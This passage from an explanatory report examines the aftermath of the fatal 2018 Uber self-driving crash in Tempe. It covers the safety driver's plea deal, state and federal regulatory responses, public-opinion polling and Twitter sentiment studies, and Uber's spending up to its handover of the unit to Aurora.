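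Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on her company phone, which conflicts with the NTSB's account. Even in their version, she was looking away from the road, but for work.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment before trial on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2023). The television station KTNV reported that the original charge carried at least a year in prison. Under the plea agreement, the court could reduce her felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

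Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Because of that settlement, Polk's decision and the plea, no court examined at trial how much responsibility Uber bore. The NTSB's report remains the fullest official account of the company's role in the crash.

### Official actions that cited Tempe

Arizona acted first, on 26 March 2018, when Governor Doug Ducey told the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing. Uber had already stopped its tests in every city a week earlier, so the order's immediate effect was to keep it from restarting in Arizona when it chose. The order applied only to Uber, and in November 2019 the NTSB pointed out that other developers could still test their cars in Arizona as Uber had.

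Uber chose not to renew its California testing permit, which expired at the end of March 2018. The state's motor vehicle department told the company that any new application would have to address the investigation in Arizona.

Pennsylvania provides the best evidence that the crash changed a rule. The state had no testing guidance when Uber was driving in Pittsburgh before the crash. A Pennsylvania task force published guidance in July 2018, and its members told the NTSB that the crash and the way Uber had run its tests "significantly influenced" the guidance. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive drivers. To test above 25 mph, they needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a driver working alone. The state sent back questions to all six applicants before it approved any.

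The crash was only one reason for Pennsylvania's guidance. The task force had existed since June 2016 and would probably have published something eventually. The permits were voluntary, but every company testing in the state had obtained one by the time of the NTSB's report.

Other measures followed, but there is little sign that the crash caused them. California's rules for cars with nobody inside took effect in April 2018, but the state had approved them in February, before the crash. In May the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, issued guidelines on testing. AAMVA advised each state to choose a lead agency and set up a committee, as Arizona had done in 2015, but did not advise states to require a safety plan from developers.

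### The NTSB's recommendations and NHTSA's reply

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. This division is unclear for a self-driving test car because the vehicle does the driving. NHTSA had no safety standards for automated driving systems. Its guidance listed twelve safety topics, such as how a system detects objects, and invited developers to describe their approach to each in a "safety self-assessment". Developers did not have to submit one, and NHTSA did not evaluate those it received.

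By November 2019, 16 developers had submitted self-assessments, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. When the NTSB presented its findings, its investigator Ensar Becic said some of the self-assessments "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Jennifer Homendy, a board member, proposed that NHTSA rename its guidance from "A Vision for Safety" to "A Vision for Lax Safety".

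The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to four organisations that December and asked each to reply within 90 days. The table gives each recommendation's status as listed in the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of its work on automated vehicles, and in NHTSA's list of open recommendations.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Make safety self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads, and evaluate them | Both recommendations open |
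| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit | No closing date listed |
| AAMVA | Tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Closed 15 December 2020 |
| Uber ATG | Finish building a formal system for managing safety | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The NTSB can close a recommendation even if little has changed in practice. To satisfy its recommendation, AAMVA only had to inform and encourage the states, which remained free to do nothing. By the time the NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber, another company had owned Uber ATG for more than three years.

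NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March 2020 that mandatory reports would not be appropriate "at this time" because developers had not agreed on how to judge a system's safety from such information. It considered voluntary disclosure the quickest route to transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider mandatory reports once there was more agreement.

NHTSA's argument gives some reason not to evaluate the reports, since the NTSB itself acknowledged that there was no standard test for whether an automated driving system perceives the road well enough. But it doesn't justify letting developers submit nothing. A regulator also doesn't need to measure machine perception to ask how often a company checks that its drivers are watching the road, and the answer would have exposed Uber's main weakness in Tempe.

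NHTSA had taken a similar position before. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, the NTSB asked it to verify that carmakers restricted such systems to the roads they were designed for. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called this approach misguided in testimony to the Senate, *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), the day after the board adopted its Tempe report. NHTSA kept to this approach for at least the first two years after Herzberg's death.

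NHTSA later moved towards regulation. In December 2020 it published an early notice about a possible framework for ADS safety, and the NTSB responded in *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM*. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving either an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance, the most serious ones within a day. Tempe was at most one reason for the order, which came more than three years later, under a new administration, and also covered systems like Tesla's, which had been in several fatal crashes by then. The order applies only after a crash, whereas the NTSB wanted regulators to see a company's safety plans before its cars were on the road.

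### Federal law in 2026

Congress was already working on a self-driving law when Herzberg died. The House had passed a bill in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved its own version, the AV START Act, a month later. Several Democratic senators were holding up the Senate bill before the crash because they thought its safety provisions were too weak. The crash strengthened their argument and may have helped defeat the bill, which expired at the end of that Congress without a vote by the full Senate.

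A successor bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would set safety standards, override state laws on self-driving vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). Depending on its final wording, it could displace state safeguards like those Pennsylvania introduced after the Tempe death.

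The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted against the bill, but still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor (2026) listed no further action after that vote. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the full committee would agree.

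Legislation on self-driving lorries has made more progress. On 22 May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill that includes the first national framework for these vehicles, according to the Office of Congressman Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). In July, Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess.

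Supporters of both bills mostly cite the benefits of putting more autonomous vehicles on the road. Fong's office pointed to other countries' progress with autonomous trucks, and Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, argued that self-driving cars would save lives by reducing human error. In response to recent mishaps, the Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

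The rules still depend heavily on the state. Sumwalt told the Senate in 2019 that 21 states had no regulations on testing automated driving systems. In 2026, Virginia still had no specific law on testing or deploying autonomous vehicles, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars*. Waymo was already mapping roads there with human drivers, and a group of legislators had recommended a pilot programme supervised by the state's motor vehicle department.

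## Public confidence: polls, surveys and social media

Poll results changed within three weeks of Elaine Herzberg's death, while federal rules barely changed in the two years after it. The most useful series of polls comes from AAA, a federation of American motor clubs, which began asking drivers in 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. AAA surveyed drivers both before and after the crash, in December 2017 and from 5 to 8 April 2018.

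In December 2017, 63% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and by April 2018 the figure was 73% (Korosec, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). AAA attributed the change to recent high-profile incidents and concluded that trust had "quickly eroded" (*American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips*, 2018).

The 10-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error. Government Technology reported that AAA interviewed 1,014 people by landline and mobile phone in April, with a margin of error of 4 points. The December sample was almost as large, at 1,004. If its margin was also 4 points, the margin for the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points.

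More drivers were afraid of self-driving cars a year before the crash than just after it. AAA put the share at 78% in early 2017, Fortune (2017) reported. It fell to 63% by the end of that year, then rose to 73% by April 2018.

AAA's December 2017 survey found less fear of self-driving vehicles than its other four surveys up to January 2019, which all put the share of respondents who were afraid between 71% and 78%. The first, in early 2016, found 75%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Study*, and the last found 71%, according to AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). If attitudes really improved in 2017, the events of March 2018 reversed most of that improvement. If the December figure was only temporarily low, fear would probably have risen again anyway. AAA published both interpretations in March 2019. It said in its press release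 that attitudes "have not rebounded" from the incidents of 2018, but in its fact sheet, AAA (2019), it described feelings as "mostly unchanged" over the years.

Sampling error alone can't explain a 15-point fall. Fear also fell steeply in 2017 among baby boomers (from 85% to 68%) and millennials (from 73% to 49%), so people's answers probably did change that year. But AAA did not tie the change to any particular event, and a shift that large with no obvious cause could also reverse without one. Kelley Coyner, who ran a company that helped communities deploy self-driving vehicles, told Government Technology that polls had shown such "ups and downs, generally without explanation". She called the April result instructive but not conclusive. She had a commercial reason to play it down, but the earlier figures support her.

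AAA described millennials as the generation most affected, because the share who were afraid rose from 49% to 64%. The 64% was still 9 points below their figure for early 2017. The millennial sample was much smaller than the full sample. If it was a quarter of the size, the margin of error for the change between the two surveys would be about 11 points. The 15-point rise would exceed that, but it would be hard to show that millennials reacted more strongly than everyone else. Fear rose by similar amounts among men (from 52% to 63%) and women (from 73% to 83%).

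In April AAA also asked about being outside a car, as Herzberg had been, and found that 63% of adults would feel less safe near a self-driving vehicle while walking or cycling. In December, 46% of drivers had said they would feel less safe sharing the road with one. The 17-point difference may not reflect a rise in concern, because the December question, as Korosec reported it, did not mention walking or cycling, and people may feel more exposed outside a car.

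### A second death five days later

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. A week later Tesla confirmed that Autopilot had been on. AAA began its April interviews six days after that, when people had heard about both this death and the one in Tempe, so their effects on the survey results cannot be separated.

Autopilot, unlike Uber's system, only assists a human driver, so a well-informed person might have thought the Tesla death irrelevant to AAA's question about fully self-driving vehicles, but many drivers are not that well informed. In January 2024, four in ten either thought they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep or weren't sure, although no such car was on sale, according to Carey, in *AAA*.

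AAA's main question was also about riding in a self-driving vehicle, and Herzberg was a pedestrian. The Tesla crash, which killed the person in the driver's seat, was closer to the situation in the question.

An earlier Tesla crash gives some idea of how much an Autopilot death changes opinion by itself. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The news came out on 30 June. The consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans online in mid-July and compared the results with a similar survey from six weeks earlier. Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that interest in self-driving had dropped by about 3 points, while awareness of the technology had risen by about 10.

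Another consultancy, Boston Consulting Group, surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China that July and found no significant change from the previous year. About 48% of Americans were willing to try a fully self-driving car, slightly fewer than in August 2015. In China, willingness rose from 75% to 81%. AAA's figure rose from 75% in early 2016 to 78% in early 2017, which AAA described as unchanged.

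Opinion therefore hardly moved after the 2016 Autopilot death, but fear rose by 10 points after the two deaths of March 2018. This suggests the Tempe death accounted for more of the rise than the second Tesla crash. The comparison is loose because AlixPartners and Boston Consulting Group asked about interest and willingness, not fear, and AAA's 2017 survey came months after news of the 2016 death. A second Autopilot death may also have alarmed people more than the first, especially so soon after Herzberg's.

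An experiment could separate the effects of the two crashes on public confidence. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a report of one crash, the other, or neither. AAA, AlixPartners and Boston Consulting Group instead ran ordinary surveys of people who had all been exposed to the same news.

### Asking people if the crash changed their minds

In a 2019 survey, BikePGH, a cycling charity in Pittsburgh, reminded people that a self-driving vehicle had killed Herzberg and asked how the event had changed their opinion, as pedestrians or cyclists, about sharing the road with such vehicles. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analysed the 726 complete responses. Of the respondents, 263 (36%) said their opinion had become more negative, 442 (61%) reported no change, and 21 (3%) said it had become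 more positive.

Pittsburgh was the home of Uber's self-driving programme, and 62% of the respondents had been near a self-driving vehicle while walking. Half of the respondents were members of BikePGH, but members and non-members gave similar answers, with 35% and 38% respectively having become more negative. People who fill in a cycling charity's survey are probably unusual even if they don't belong to it, and the results are little evidence of what Americans who had never seen such a car thought.

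Asking people to recall a change of opinion is also unreliable, because they often misremember what they used to think and infer it from what they think now. Someone who already disliked self-driving cars in 2017 could sincerely report in 2019 that the crash had put them off. Of the people who said their opinion had become more negative, 40% disapproved at least somewhat of testing the cars on Pittsburgh's streets, compared with 6% of those who reported no change. The crash may have caused that gap, or people with existing doubts may have been more likely to say it had affected them.

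It would have been better to ask the same people before and after the crash. BikePGH ran a survey in 2017, starting with its donors, but Ogungbire and Pulugurtha used only the 2019 answers. They suggest that positive information about the vehicles can offset the effect of a crash. Their data can't establish this, because nobody gave respondents such information and measured its effect.

The respondents' current feelings are more informative than their memories. A year after the crash, BikePGH asked these cyclists and pedestrians to rate how safe they felt sharing the road with self-driving cars, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe), and to do the same for cars with human drivers. The published figures add up to 62% giving self-driving cars a 4 or 5 and only 17% giving human drivers the same. The 263 people who had become more negative about self-driving cars still tended to feel safer around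 them than around human drivers. Of these, 94 gave self-driving cars a 4 or 5, and 44 gave human drivers a 4 or 5.

### What Twitter posts can show

Studies of Twitter posts don't rely on people's memories, because users wrote the posts at the time. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, used five keywords to collect more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and the 15 days after the crashes of March 2018, and classified each tweet's tone with software. The share of tweets about "self-driving/autonomous" technology that were negative rose from 14% before the crashes to 46% after.

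Tweets about Uber changed less. The negative share rose from 19% to 30%, and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%. Most people who mentioned Uber were probably writing about ordinary rides, which would have diluted the tweets about the crash, so the smaller change doesn't show that the crash hurt the technology's reputation more than the company's.

The jump from 14% to 46% is more than three times the rise in AAA's poll, but the two figures measure different things. Software of this kind classifies posts by their words, so it can count a post as negative for repeating the headline that a self-driving car has killed a woman, though its author may have no opinion about the technology or the same opinion as before. Much of the increase therefore probably comes from people sharing bad news. Penmetsa and colleagues also measured the Uber and Tesla crashes together, so, like AAA, they have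 difficulty separating the effects of the two. Fifteen days is also too short to show whether the tone recovered.

In *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024) analyzed six million tweets from 2012 to 2021. About 41% were negative, 33% positive and 27% neutral. They used an algorithm to find the date that best divided the tweets into two periods with different sentiment. The break fell between May and June 2016, with a mostly positive period before it and a mostly negative one after it. They concluded that the 2016 Tesla death had started the negative period and Herzberg's death had reinforced it.

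On this evidence, Tempe was not the turning point, because sentiment on Twitter had already been negative for almost two years. The Tesla crash is a doubtful explanation for the break, because it did not become public until 30 June 2016 and hardly anyone could have reacted to it earlier that month. The algorithm may have placed the break a few weeks early, or something else may have started the change.

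Wider public opinion did not follow sentiment on Twitter. The polls of 2016 found little change after the Tesla death, and AAA recorded a 15-point fall in fear of self-driving vehicles during 2017, in the middle of a period that Sauvayre and colleagues classified as negative. Only a minority of Americans used Twitter, and a small share of users, including news outlets and companies, wrote a large share of the posts. Tweets are therefore poor evidence of what most people thought, though they are good evidence of how much attention the crash received and how negative the coverage was.

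### How long the fear lasted

AAA's next survey, of 1,008 adults from 10 to 13 January 2019, found that 71% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles. This was about the same as the 73% in April 2018, so the rise had lasted at least nine months.

Despite this fear, 55% of drivers in the same survey thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, a forecast that AAA considered too optimistic. Among those who disagreed, 53% thought people wouldn't trust the cars and 34% thought the technology wouldn't be ready.

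The effect of the crash is much harder to follow after January 2019 because AAA changed its survey method. It had been interviewing people by telephone, but from 2020 it used a panel of households, most of whom answered online. AAA warned in *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the results were not directly comparable with those of earlier years. The table gives all the readings. The three figures marked with an asterisk are 100 minus the other two answers.

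| Survey | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure | Adults interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | 20% | 5%* | – |
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – | 1,004 |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 1,014 |
| January 2019 | 71% | – | – | 1,008 |
| *New method* | | | | |
| January 2020 | 60%* | 12% | 28% | 1,301 |
| January 2021 | 54% | 14%* | 32% | – |
| January 2022 | 55% | – | – | 1,107 |
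| January 2023 | 68% | – | – | 1,140 |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1,220 |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | 1,095 |

The 11-point fall in reported fear in 2019 probably reflects the survey's move from telephone interviews to an online form, rather than fading memories of the crash. The share of people who would trust a self-driving car also fell, from 20% in April 2018 to 12% in 2020, which would not have happened if public confidence were recovering. The "unsure" group quadrupled, and an online form probably makes it easier to choose "unsure" than a telephone interview does.

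In the same 2020 survey, 69% of people said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if it had a human backup driver. Safety drivers evidently still reassured people, even though one had failed to prevent Herzberg's death in the best-known self-driving crash.

AAA's survey figures from 2021 onward can be compared with one another, according to Valdosta Today. The Denver Gazette's *Survey* (2021) reported that 54% of respondents were afraid of self-driving vehicles that year. The figure was 55% in January 2022 and rose to 68% by January 2023. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said in AASHTO Journal's *AAA* that the organisation had not expected such a dramatic decline in trust. He partly blamed high-profile crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing vehicle technology.

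That 13-point rise was at least as large as the one after Tempe, and Brannon did not attribute it to any single crash. Fear did not rise in January 2024, three months after a widely reported crash in San Francisco involving a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. It may have had little room to rise because it had jumped the year before. Still, AAA's results do not track the best-known self-driving crashes closely enough to attribute every increase to the latest crash.

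By January 2025, the share of respondents who feared self-driving vehicles had fallen to 61%, according to InsideEVs. The 5-point drop from 2024 was within the margin of error for a difference between two surveys, so it may not reflect a real change. Puma explained in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that AAA based the 2025 figure on the 888 people who qualified for the study.

A separate set of surveys also gives little sign that the Tempe crash caused a temporary drop in trust. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports on about 2,000 people a year. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis included only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of it. That should have reduced the confusion between Autopilot and a self-driving car.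 The surveys began in 2019, so they have no data from before the crash, but a temporary drop should have been followed by a recovery in later years. Instead, drivers' trust in Levels 4 and 5 and their comfort with robotaxis declined from 2019 to 2025, while trust in Level 2 driver assistance rose.

The AAA Foundation suggested that media coverage of robotaxis' mistakes, such as driving past stopped school buses, had contributed to drivers' concerns. This is plausible, but its surveys did not ask people which news they had seen. A decline that continued for seven years after the crash must have a more recent cause than Herzberg's death.

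### Opinion and use in 2026

When AAA ran its 2018 surveys, almost nobody had ridden in a car with no human driver, so drivers were answering a hypothetical question. Even in 2026, after Waymo and others had opened services in several cities, few people had ridden in one. Pew Research Center put the share at 5% in a February survey (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Batur and Pendyala, of Arizona State University, put it at about 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March.

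The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May. Most were sceptical that driverless taxis were safe, even though Waymo operates there, and only 5% had recently used one, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

AAA argued in 2019 that hands-on experience and better education would ease people's fears. So far, the evidence for education is weak. The market research firm J.D. Power found that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, but its index of confidence in the technology stayed at 39 out of 100, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*.

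People can be uneasy about driverless cars without a crash like Tempe nearby. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about the cars. Many people seem to dislike the idea of handing over control, regardless of what has happened on their own roads. That would also explain why three-quarters of American drivers were afraid in 2016, before Uber had begun testing in Arizona.

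Fear expressed in polls also does not reliably predict what people will do. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, but more of them would consider using it.

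## What the crash did to Uber's own programme

The crash was more likely to change Uber's plans than any other company's, because Uber had written the software, employed the safety driver and put its name on the car. To go public in 2019, Uber had to publish accounts that show its quarterly spending on self-driving before and after Herzberg's death.

### Nine months off the road

Uber stopped its test cars in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto the day after the crash (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). A year earlier, a human driver had turned left into one of Uber's cars in Tempe and knocked it onto its side. Uber paused its programme then too, but resumed after two days. After the 2018 crash, its cars did not drive themselves on public roads for nine months.

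Uber had hoped for a shorter break. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told NBC in April 2018 that the company remained "absolutely committed" to self-driving vehicles, Automotive World reported. In May, Uber announced that it hoped to resume testing in Pittsburgh by the summer.

The same announcement ended the Arizona programme. Uber dismissed about 300 test drivers there on 23 May, according to an Arizona Republic story cited in *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018). That is more than the 254 safety drivers Uber had in Tempe at the time of the crash, so the number may include other test staff. Uber did not plan to return to Arizona whatever the federal investigation found. It wanted to test close to its engineers, most of whom worked in Pittsburgh, and the governor had already suspended its testing. The Arizona closure is the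 change at Uber that is easiest to attribute to the crash, because the company had been planning to open a service there that year.

Pittsburgh's mayor, William Peduto, was unhappy to learn from social media that Uber planned to resume testing in his city. Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reported that he wanted the company to wait until the federal investigation was over. He also wanted it to limit the cars to 25 mph, so that a pedestrian would be more likely to survive being hit, and to alert the safety driver whenever a car broke the speed limit. Uber had meanwhile hired Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, to advise it on safety culture, and in November it published a safety report of the kind NHTSA invited developers to submit.

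Fortune reported that the cars were back on the road by 20 December 2018. They were limited to the one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber had accepted Peduto's speed limit but had not waited for the NTSB, which took another eleven months to finish its investigation.

Uber also closed its self-driving truck project in July 2018, during the halt. It did so to concentrate on cars, according to TechSpot's *Investors encourage Uber to offload money-guzzling self-driving vehicle unit*. The crash may have forced that choice by making the car programme slower and harder to run. But Uber had acquired the truck project with Otto, the start-up at the centre of the Waymo lawsuit, and had fired Otto's founder more than a year earlier. The project had few defenders left, and Uber might well have dropped it without the crash.

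### What Uber was spending

In August 2018 The Information reported that the self-driving unit had lost between $125 million and $200 million in each of the previous six quarters, and that investors had told Uber it would be wise to sell. The details came from one unnamed person, according to a Reuters summary published in The Star, *Uber told by investors to sell self-driving unit* (2018). TechSpot cited the same story's figure of at least $2 billion spent in three years.

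Uber's own accounts show much less. In its share prospectus, Uber (2019) reported the following research and development costs for Uber ATG and its "other technology programs", which included a flying-car project. The figures exclude employees' pay in shares.

| Quarter | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $83 million | $117 million |
| April to June | $101 million | $129 million |
| July to September | $91 million | $116 million |
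| October to December | $102 million | $89 million |

Uber's spending reached the bottom of the reported range in only the last of the six quarters before The Information's story. Including pay in shares, Uber spent $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, or about $1.07 billion over the three years. The source may have counted costs that Uber did not book as research, such as buying the cars, but without a breakdown there is no good reason to prefer $200 million a quarter to the figures in the prospectus. Cruise, the General Motors company, spent more than Uber, according to Carrier Management (2019).

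Quarterly spending on the programme peaked just after the crash, when Uber had no self-driving cars operating on public roads. Engineers probably account for most of the cost of such a programme, and Uber kept them. Spending then fell by $40 million between the second quarter and the fourth. Uber attributed the fall to delaying investments in the unit until 2019, but did not explain the delay.

The dismissals in Arizona can account for only a little of that. If each of the 300 drivers cost Uber $60,000 a year, which is a guess, letting them go saved $4.5 million a quarter. Closing the truck project probably saved more. The halt in testing is a likely reason for the rest, because Uber didn't need to hurry to equip new test cars while it couldn't use the ones it had. If so, the crash lowered Uber's spending for a quarter or two. Uber still spent 19% more in 2018 than in 2017, compared with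 an increase of 67% the year before.

The dip didn't last. Uber's self-driving and other technology projects lost $130 million in the final quarter of 2019, even after $25 million in revenue from Toyota for joint work, according to results Uber published in February 2021. That implies costs of about $155 million, well above the 2018 peak. The comparison is inexact because this measure can include costs other than research, but the figures don't suggest that Uber was scaling back the programme.

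### Who was still willing to invest

The investors who wanted Uber to sell the programme were complaining about its losses, most of which came before the crash. The Information's story covered six quarters of losses, and Herzberg died near the end of the fifth. The losses alone gave the investors an argument for selling, though the crash may have strengthened it.

In August 2018, Toyota invested $500 million in Uber as a whole rather than in its self-driving unit, and the companies announced a plan to put self-driving Toyota Sienna minivans on Uber's network, according to Scoop's *Toyota, DENSO and SoftBank to Invest $1 Billion in Uber ATG*. In October, the Financial Times reported that Uber was considering making the unit a separate company and selling minority stakes in it, which would spread the cost while leaving Uber in control (Reisinger, 2018, *Uber May Be Preparing to Spin Off Its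 Self-Driving Car Unit*).

Uber did almost exactly that six months later. On 18 April 2019 Toyota (2019) announced that it, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund, a technology investment fund, would invest $1 billion in a new company that would own Uber ATG. Uber listed the contributions as $400 million from Toyota, $333 million from SoftBank and $267 million from Denso. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion including the new money, a figure repeated by Toyota's lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton, in *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). The three investors were to get about 14% of the unit, and Uber got enough to cover roughly two years of spending at the 2018 rate.

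That valuation might have been lower if the investors had had no other ties to Uber. Toyota and SoftBank already owned shares in Uber, which had filed to go public a week earlier, and a high price for the self-driving unit would help Uber sell its shares. Toyota and Denso also signed an agreement to develop hardware with the unit, so they may have paid partly to gain a customer.

Even so, $1 billion in cash is a substantial investment. All three investors made it thirteen months after Herzberg's death, knowing about the crash, the halt and the slow restart. They might have paid more if the crash had never happened, but nobody published a comparable price for the unit from before March 2018, so the size of any discount is unknown.

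### What Uber told people buying its shares

Uber's prospectus included the crash among the risks that a company must disclose when it sells shares. Uber wrote that it had suspended testing for several months and called this "a setback for our autonomous vehicle technology efforts". It warned that further crashes could bring lawsuits, bad publicity and closer attention from regulators.

Lawyers write such passages to be complete, because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. The mention of Tempe therefore reveals little about how much the crash mattered to Uber's managers. Their admissions about competitors reveal more, because companies are reluctant to say they are behind. Uber expected some rivals to deploy self-driving cars on a large scale before it did. It noted that Waymo had already begun a commercial service, and warned that a rival without drivers to pay could charge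 much less for a ride.

Uber's ambitions had shrunk as well. Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and former chief executive, had once called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). In its IPO prospectus, Uber instead predicted "a long period of hybrid autonomy", in which self-driving vehicles would handle particular kinds of trip while human drivers served most customers, according to MediaPost's *Uber files for IPO, hedges bets on driverless cars*.

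Uber's change of chief executive also helps explain this change. Kalanick left in 2017, and by that autumn the programme's managers were already worried that his successor, Khosrowshahi, might cancel it, so Khosrowshahi's caution partly predates Herzberg's death. The programme he described to investors in 2019 was still large. VentureBeat's *Uber’s 250 autonomous cars have driven millions of miles* reported that the unit had grown from 40 researchers in 2015 to about 1,000 staff and had built more than 250 vehicles.

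### Handing the unit to Aurora

On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer Uber ATG to Aurora, a self-driving technology start-up. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal and received shares but no cash, although news reports called it a sale. According to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to the US financial regulator, Uber expected to own about 26% of Aurora, or about 40% together with the unit's outside investors and the employees who moved. Smart Cities Dive reported that about 1,200 people were due to move. The deal closed in January 2021.

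The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). At that price, a 40% stake was worth $4 billion. Subtracting Uber's $400 million leaves roughly $3.6 billion for the unit, about half of its value in April 2019. This estimate is rough and may be too high, because investors had valued Aurora at only $2.5 billion in 2019, according to *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020), and much of the increase came from this deal.

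Investors already knew about the crash when they valued the unit in April 2019, so the crash itself can't explain why the unit later lost half its value. The NTSB's findings, published in November 2019, can explain at most part of the loss. They showed a worse safety culture than investors may have assumed.

### Why Uber gave up

The pandemic began between the two valuations. Uber reported that its net revenue from rides, after some payments to drivers, was 66% lower in the second quarter of 2020 than a year earlier. Ride bookings were still down by half at the end of the year. Food delivery more than doubled over the same period, and Uber moved its money into that business.

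Uber was getting rid of several other businesses at the time. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reported that in 2020 Uber parted with Jump, its electric bicycle and scooter business, and a New York investment firm agreed to buy a $500 million stake in its freight business. Uber also handed its flying-taxi project, Elevate, to Joby Aviation in a deal that closed in the same month as Aurora's. Like Uber ATG, Elevate was expensive and years from earning money, and Uber let it go even though it had not had a fatal accident.

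When Uber published its results for 2020, Nelson Chai, its chief financial officer, cited lower costs as a benefit of these disposals and told investors that the company was on track to meet its profitability goals in 2021. He did not mention Tempe, but this proves little, since a finance chief would be unlikely to mention a death in a results announcement. His explanation fits the accounts, in which the self-driving and other technology projects lost $72 million in the last quarter of 2020, about 16% of Uber's loss on the measure it used for its profit target.

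Uber could have afforded to continue its self-driving programme. It ended 2020 with $6.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and early in 2021 it agreed to buy Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, for about $1.1 billion. The purchase price would have paid for almost four years of self-driving work at the latest rate of loss, but Uber judged Drizly the better use of the money. The pandemic made a distant and uncertain return much harder to defend, but it did not force the company out of self-driving.

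Before the crash, Uber planned to open its Arizona service by December 2018. In November 2019, Khosrowshahi thought robot drivers could start on simple routes within three to five years, or between late 2022 and late 2024, according to Automotive World. The expected start had moved back by at least four years, while the cars had been off the road for nine months.

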